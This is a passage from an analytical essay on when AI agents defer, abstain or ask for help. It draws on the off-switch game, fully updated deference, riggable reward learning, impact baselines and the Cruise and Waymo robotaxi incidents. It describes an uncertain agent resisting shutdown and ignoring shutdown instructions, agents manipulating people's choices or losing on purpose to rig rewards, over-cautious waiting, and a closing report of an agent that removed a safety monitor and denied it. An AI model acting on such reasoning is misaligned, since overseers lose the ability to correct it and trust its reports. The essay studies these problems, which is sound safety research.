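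Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is another in which they behave the same way until event $E$ happens and then do whatever earns the most proxy reward. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no evidence from before $E$ can distinguish them. The pessimistic agent's safety proof depends on a similar pair of hypotheses, but in that proof the untested hypothesis makes the agent more careful.

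The second hypothesis takes more bits to describe because it must specify the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. If it takes 100 extra bits, the predictor gives it at least $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the first. An agent that waits for $E$ and then pursues the proxy as hard as it can has a total KL divergence of at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, however long it runs. Over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action.

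More training data barely helps. As some events become familiar, the next unprecedented event takes slightly longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A chi-squared penalty on the whole run could be much stricter. If the base model gave the agent's plan a probability of $2^{-100}$, the chi-squared divergence would be about $10^{30}$. But the penalty would be just as large for a good plan that was equally unlikely, so the agent could do little that was unlikely under its base model.

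Current systems are too weak to show the full failure, so Cohen and colleagues instead fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, a strong language model at the time. Mixtral rarely assigned very low probability to simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

They propose a different base model, which asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted person would do. This changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, but the method requires too much computation to run exactly, and they had no way to test an approximation.

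A model trained on doctors' decisions from before mechanical ventilation existed would face this problem with its first brain-dead patient. Continuing and stopping treatment are both simple policies, and the records couldn't rule out either, so a KL penalty would do little to prevent the agent from choosing whichever scored higher on the proxy. The proposed base model would ask a doctor instead.

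## Whether an agent unsure of its goal will keep deferring

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its mentor for help because its designers programmed it to. An agent that judges every action, including asking, by its expected results would need a reason to keep asking. Uncertainty about its goal might give it one, since a person may know something about the goal that the agent does not. Whether that reason lasts depends on how much the agent can learn about the goal and whether there is anything to learn yet.

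### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

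A rational person who knows $U$ approves the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives the robot $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0) \ge 0$$

The gain from deferring is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. But the person's choice has to depend on $U$. If the robot expected shutdowns to happen at random, it would gain nothing by deferring.

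Plan A from the earlier table of readings and plans shows the size of the gain. It scores 10 under reading R1, which has a probability of 0.8, and −20 under R2, so acting at once is worth 4. If a well-informed person can veto the plan, it goes ahead only under R1 and is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose that the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever reading is right. Deferring is then worth

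$$0.8(1-e) \times 10 + 0.2e \times (-20) = 8 - 12e$$

This is more than 4 only if $e$ is below 1/3. As the agent becomes surer of R1, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Probability of R1 | Value of acting at once | Value with a perfect veto | Agent defers if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Sometimes an agent should not defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't just make the agent very unsure of everything so that it defers, because it would then be bad at choosing which plans to propose.

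### Listening without obeying

The required accuracy can be high even in ordinary cases. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant called Rob that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2%, booking without asking is worth more on average.

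Neth points out that deferring is different from learning. An agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by hearing the answer before it acts, as long as it can then do as it likes and listening doesn't itself reduce its utility. But it may still not do what the person says. If the person vetoing plan A errs 40% of the time, a veto lowers the probability of R1 only from 0.8 to about 0.73. Acting beats waiting at any probability above 2/3, so the agent goes ahead anyway. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down people's preferences exactly. Once people can err, the agent's deference depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard to get right.

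Even a person who never errs may lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the game in which an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which system the code is for, and only the person knows which system the computer runs. Code that matches the system scores 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair can average at most 1. They average 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new.

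Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it observes everything the person observes. In the original game, the person's only advantage is knowing their own preferences, so an agent that learned those preferences would not need to defer either.

### Fully updated deference

The original game lasts one round, and the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has argued that a sufficiently capable agent would do this. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the argument in detail.

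The agent begins with three possible utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, and believes that people know which is right. It starts to pursue $U_1$, and people move towards the off switch. The agent infers that $U_1$ is wrong and gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ a probability of one half each.

Suppose an agent is unsure which of two objective functions is right, and its best compromise between them would achieve 50% of what is possible under either one. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they want and achieve 60% under the right function, because they know which one it is. Shutting down therefore beats compromising, even though people are less capable than the agent. But if the agent avoids shutdown and studies people until it knows which function is right, it can then achieve nearly 100%. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

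An uncertain agent's long-run behavior depends on $T$, the goal it would have after taking account of all the evidence it could collect. If $T$ is not what people want, the agent will eventually act like one that had $T$ as its fixed goal from the beginning.

Arbital explains why an agent would not keep deferring if designers tried to keep it uncertain by choosing a goal about which people's behaviour reveals nothing. The agent defers because it expects people to do well under whichever function is right, which is possible only if their behaviour depends on that function. If it did not, the agent would gain nothing by deferring. It would average over the possibilities it could not rule out and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

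### Whether the prior is to blame

One reply is that all the trouble comes from a faulty prior. If one of the three functions is what people want, and the agent has correctly identified it and can pursue it better than they can, then shutting the agent down would be a mistake by people's own standards. The agent's resistance is harmful only if the true goal was missing from its list or if it reasons badly from the evidence.

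Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a similar reply in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He objected that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if the prior left out the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people would probably still do far better than they could on their own. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worth the resources it takes, which can happen well before the agent is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to end up far from human values.

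An invented extension of plan A shows how a faulty prior stops an agent from deferring. Suppose people want something that fits neither R1 nor R2, but the agent gives every other reading a probability of zero. If each human action it observes is twice as likely under R1 as under R2, ten observations raise the odds on R1 from 4 to 1 to about 4,000 to 1. The agent will then override a veto unless it puts people's error rate below about 1 in 2,000. It cannot learn from the observations that both readings are wrong, because it has no third reading to compare them with.

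A programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, depending on a fact that only the person knows. Because of a sign error, the agent thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54. It ignores an instruction to shut down because the action looks good to it whatever it learns from the instruction about the hidden fact. Hard-coding the agent to obey solves the problem in this game, but the problem returns if the agent can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

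The reply is therefore right about the cause, but it doesn't solve the designers' problem. They want an off switch in case their method of teaching the agent its goal is wrong, and the agent's uncertainty comes from that same method. Uncertainty alone can't protect them against a method that would give the wrong answer even with unlimited evidence. It can still help for a while, because an agent with much left to learn has a reason to defer, and designers may be able to improve the prior before the agent has learned everything it can.

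Some recent proposals make deference part of the goal instead. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it, and notes that the off-switch result covers only agents that already try to maximize a person's utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give a shutdown instruction priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. Such an agent doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal to stop when told, but designers still have to specify correctly what counts as an instruction and as disobedience.

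### When there is nothing yet to discover

How much this dispute matters when a goal breaks down depends on the kind of breakdown. The designers of the mouse in the maze meant it to seek the cheese, so one reading of its goal is correct. If the mouse's prior includes that reading, its deference fades as it learns the right goal, which does little harm. But its deference may fade just as quickly if its prior includes only corners and walls, and it will then learn the wrong goal.

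Doctors in 1960 had not settled on one reading of "dead". An agent that treated the right reading as a hidden fact would eventually run out of relevant evidence and average over the possible readings. Plan A would still be worth 4, more than any other option except asking, and asking would not settle the reading, because nobody had the answer.

Such an agent might also come to distrust the people it asks. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options they cannot compare may look irrational to the agent, because they may choose differently on different occasions. Suppose an undecided doctor gives inconsistent answers, and the agent concludes that the doctor errs half the time. That exceeds the one-third limit for plan A, so the agent stops deferring on exactly the cases that the concept leaves open. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people leave some options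 unranked, which could allow the agent to distinguish an undecided doctor from an unreliable one.

Designers could instead define the goal as whatever reading people eventually adopt. Plan A is worth 4 before people decide, but once they have, the agent can score 10 by carrying out whichever of plan A or plan B suits the chosen reading. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the matter open until people decide, which an agent looking for a hidden fact does not have.

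### The incentive to influence the decision

An agent whose score depends on a decision can also gain by changing the decision. Suppose plan B is unavailable, and the agent can score 10 if people adopt R1 but only 3, from plan C, if they adopt R2. If it leaves them alone, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. If it can talk them into R1, it gets 10, so it would sacrifice up to 1.4 points to persuade them. A hospital agent whose goal is to keep its patients alive would have a similar reason to argue for the heart-based definition of death, because more of them would count as alive under it.

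In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process *riggable* if the agent can push the expected result towards a goal that is easier to achieve. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even with a penalty of 1 under both goals for doing so, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

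They also trained agents on a small grid where one square held money and another a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. If it did not ask, its learning process treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so heading for the money had an expected reward of 4.9, although it earned −0.1 under the correct goal.

Preventing the agent from changing the probability of each reward is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its colour wins. Suppose it can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win before the toss. Each reward still has a probability of one half, but the agent is now rewarded for losing. It makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

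Their solution is to make the goal depend only on facts that the agent can't affect. Suppose an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. It can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For the patient on a ventilator, the goal could refer to the definition of death that a committee would have adopted without the agent.

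This removes the incentive to lobby, but the reading again becomes a fact for the agent to estimate. Once the agent can predict the hypothetical committee well, it has little reason to listen to the real one, even if the real one has since thought of something better. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. So designers who want people to be able to revise the goal later must limit the agent's influence over those people in some other way.

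Basing the goal on people's earlier wishes can also cause problems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes his ratings as he gives them will convert him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. A system that keeps to his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he had already been a believer, it would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. In population simulations, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found that tying AI systems more tightly to people's past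 preferences made the population worse off.

Even asking an undecided person can influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that people form some preferences while being asked about them, so an agent's wording may affect which interpretation they adopt. Formal results on learning people's preferences often exclude this influence. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a person's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. A committee choosing a definition of death would fit that assumption only if nothing the agent did affected the committee's deliberations, but the committee might well want to see the agent's records of patients on ventilators.

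## Whether doing nothing is safe, and what asking costs

Abstaining is only as safe as the agent's default action. In the earlier table of readings and plans, waiting scored 0 under both readings, as if nothing would change until the agent decided. Real situations keep changing, and it may be unclear what "doing nothing" means for an agent already in motion. Asking has drawbacks too, and they grow when many agents need help at once.

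### What "doing nothing" means for an agent in motion

This problem arises in research on side effects, where one common approach penalizes an agent for moving the world away from a *baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had been inactive. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) defines the two main versions. Under the *inaction baseline*, the agent has done nothing since the start. Under the *stepwise inaction baseline*, it has acted as it did up to the previous step and then does nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses a third version, the *future inaction baseline*, in which the agent stops acting from now on.

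Suppose an agent in a hospital has put a patient on a ventilator. Under each version, something different would happen if the agent did nothing.

| Baseline | When the agent is inactive | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | From the start | Dies, because nobody starts the ventilator |
| Stepwise inaction | For the latest step | Stays on the ventilator |
| Future inaction | From now on | Stays on the ventilator until it needs adjusting |

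With the first baseline, the agent has a reason to switch the ventilator off once it has earned its reward for saving the patient, because the patient would have died without the ventilator. Researchers call this *offsetting*. It isn't always bad, since an agent that opens a fridge should also close it.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, but as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out, the agent then gets no penalty for harm that doing nothing would also have caused. If a car is halfway round a bend and would leave the road without steering, it gets no penalty for driving off the road. The future inaction baseline must cover a long enough period to catch delayed effects, but a long period can bring back offsetting. *Low impact agency* warns that reversing an old change may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that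 depend on the change.

Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo is similarly ambiguous, since a moving car's status quo could be its speed, lane or route.

### A default that required a judgment

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her, as Fortune (2024) reported.

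Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. The software failed to detect the pedestrian's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as an attempt to pull out of traffic "instead of remaining stationary".

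Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers other people. If someone is under the car, the right default is to stay still. The software had to determine what kind of crash had happened to choose between these defaults, so using a default still depended on a judgment that the unusual situation had made unreliable. A rule of never moving after a collision would have required less judgment and prevented the dragging, but it would also leave more cars blocking traffic.

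### When every car asks at once

Two years later, driverless taxis caused a problem by staying still. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would occasionally ask a person to confirm its choice. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

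According to a summary of a later city hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo had also been slower to answer its hotline for emergency crews because of the surge in requests, so people trying to get the cars moved had to wait.

Help can run short quickly. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 10 requests a minute and the staff can answer 15, so requests wait very little. If a power cut triples the rate to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 15 requests every minute. After an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one takes another hour to reach the front. The same staff could have kept up if the cars had run into difficulty on different days.

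Unfamiliar situations often arrive together like this, because one event can make the world unfamiliar for every agent it affects. Agents that run the same software will also tend to become unsure at the same time. Theories of abstaining and deferring mostly leave this out. Chow's penalty for abstaining is fixed, whereas in a backlog each request raises the penalty for the others. Plaut and colleagues limit how often one agent asks over its whole run, but not how many agents ask at once.

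According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, some of the stalled taxis were also blocking other taxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the episode shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

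A shared cause can also make the problem easier to solve. Many of the cars' requests were in effect the same, so one answer could have served them all. Waymo is doing something similar by giving the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but a different kind of event could still set off a new wave of requests.

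### When waiting is worth more than acting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a choice is irreversible and more information is coming, waiting can be better than acting, even if acting has a positive expected value.

Suppose a government can build a dam that will permanently flood a valley. The dam would bring a benefit of 3 in the first year. After that it would be worth either 10 or −8, with equal probability, depending on how valuable the valley turns out to be. The government will find out which at the end of the first year.

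| Choice | If the dam turns out well | If it turns out badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 13 | −5 | 4 |
| Wait, then build only if the news is good | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting gives up the first year's benefit of 3, but it avoids a loss of 8 half the time, which is worth 4 on average. A planner who replaced the uncertain later value with its average of 1 would value building now at 4 and building a year later at only 1, and so would build at once. Henry showed that this kind of averaging leads people to make irreversible choices too often.

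The argument depends on the choice being irreversible. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it should build now and demolish the dam if the news is bad, which gives an average of 8. The argument also depends on the news arriving in time. Suppose it arrives with probability $n$, and otherwise the government builds anyway in the second year. Waiting is then worth $1 + 4n$, which beats building now only if $n$ is above 3/4.

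Finally, the options have to remain available during the wait. If the building permit expires after a year, a government that waits gets nothing. In the 1960s, keeping a brain-dead patient on a ventilator let doctors decide later whether to switch it off, but could rule out a transplant. A doctor in 1960 also had no reason to expect an answer soon, since the Harvard committee did not report until 1968.

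### How long to wait for an answer

The earlier table of readings and plans can show when an agent should stop waiting for help. Plan A scores 10 under reading R1 and −20 under R2, plan B scores −20 under R1 and 10 under R2, and plan C scores 3 under both. R1 has a probability of 0.8. If the agent asks and is told the right reading, it can score 10, minus the points it loses by asking.

An agent that maximizes its expected score picks plan A if it doesn't ask. Plan A has an expected score of 4, so the agent should be willing to give up as many as 6 points for an answer. A maxmin agent that considers every possible probability for R1 picks plan C if it doesn't ask. Plan C guarantees 3, so this agent should be willing to give up as many as 7 points.

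Suppose that asking costs 1, as before, and that each minute of delay also does some harm under either reading. The agent should then ask only if it expects an answer within these times:

| Harm per minute | Longest wait, expected score | Longest wait, maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.2 | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 1 minute | 1.2 minutes |

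If help will take longer than this, the first agent should carry out plan A and the second plan C. Plan C, the modest plan, can also be best for an agent that maximizes its expected score. If the probability of R1 is between about 0.23 and 0.77, plan C beats both A and B, and the agent should choose it whenever asking costs more than 7.

Waiting without asking is never the best option in this table, because plan C beats it under both readings. It can win only if no such plan exists. Suppose that plan C is unavailable, nobody can answer, and waiting causes a loss of $w$. Plan A then has a higher expected score than waiting if the probability of R1 is above

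$$\frac{20 - w}{30}$$

If waiting is harmless, the threshold is 2/3, as in Chow's rule. It falls to 1/2 at $w = 5$, and for any larger $w$ the agent should act on the more likely reading, however unsure it is.

The maxmin agent would be much slower to act. Plans A and B could each score −20, so it would keep waiting until the loss from waiting exceeded 20. At a loss of 19, it would still choose that certain loss over a plan with an 80% chance of scoring 10. If it could toss a coin to choose between A and B, it would stop waiting once the loss exceeded 5, because the coin toss averages −5 under either reading. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore needs a realistic score for its default action, or its caution may do more harm than the risk it avoids.

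A backlog changes these results in two ways. First, each agent's decision to ask affects how long others wait. Suppose the cars in the invented fleet face the scores in the table, with a harm of 0.2 per minute. After 25 minutes of the power cut, a new request takes 25 minutes to answer. A car that considers only its own expected score will then act instead of asking. The queue will stay at about that length, and cars that join it will gain nothing, because the wait cancels the benefit of the answer. The cars would do better on average if some of them acted sooner and kept the queue short. Their scores may also leave out harm to others, such as the patient in a delayed ambulance.

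The second is that overloaded staff may make more mistakes. If they name the wrong reading 10% of the time, an agent that follows their answers averages 7 instead of 10, before subtracting any losses from asking. The most it should give up for an answer drops from 6 to 3. If waiting does 0.2 of harm per minute, the longest worthwhile wait drops from 25 minutes to 10.

The best response in a crisis may be a plan prepared in advance, like C. As the San Francisco outage went on, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. Parking was of little use to passengers, but it was acceptable for almost anything a car had been unsure about. An exception would be the Cruise car, which could not acceptably have pulled over with a woman underneath it.

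### What developers tell their models

Developers of language models now give written guidance on when to act, ask or refuse. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable failures to a model having harmful values, knowing too little about its situation, or lacking the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. It says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe and that excessive caution is as real a risk as causing harm. Failing to help usually has a downside, though one that is sometimes worth accepting. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to weigh possible harms against the benefits of acting, including educational, creative, economic and emotional ones. In terms of the table, waiting gets a negative score that depends on the request.

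OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the changes, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should try to cover every likely meaning of an ambiguous request. It should ask for clarification when it needs to, or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not stand by a request on reflection.

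The revised text warns against following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what people "really" want, which takes the decision away from them. The model may help users reflect, but it must not treat a prediction of what they will choose as a choice they have already made. By the same reasoning, a hospital agent in 1965 could have predicted the Harvard committee's decision but should not have acted on the prediction.

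An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), discussed defaults and the drawbacks of asking in detail. If two of its highest-level rules conflicted, the model was to "default to inaction". In a conversation, the model can do this by declining, but it is less clear what inaction means for an agent that has already moved half the files in a database. For such agents, the 2025 text recommended making a backup before any irreversible step and preparing for a sudden shutdown, which make it safer to stop partway through a task.

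An agent that was unsure what a user wanted was supposed to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If the doubt remained, it was supposed to make reasonable assumptions and choose something acceptable under every plausible interpretation, as plan C is. OpenAI also warned that asking for too many confirmations could teach users to approve everything automatically. Each unnecessary question could then make later answers less reliable, even without a queue. The 2025 text said the model should never refuse unless its rules required it, partly because avoiding topics on a large scale could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

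Mowshowitz considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. One change that bears directly on default actions is that users can now explicitly override the guidance on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports Anthropic's Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Even before the revision, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained that a model should balance avoiding irreversible actions against finishing the task quickly and well.

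These documents describe what developers want, but models still often act when they should stop, as they did in AgentAbstain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before revising the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.
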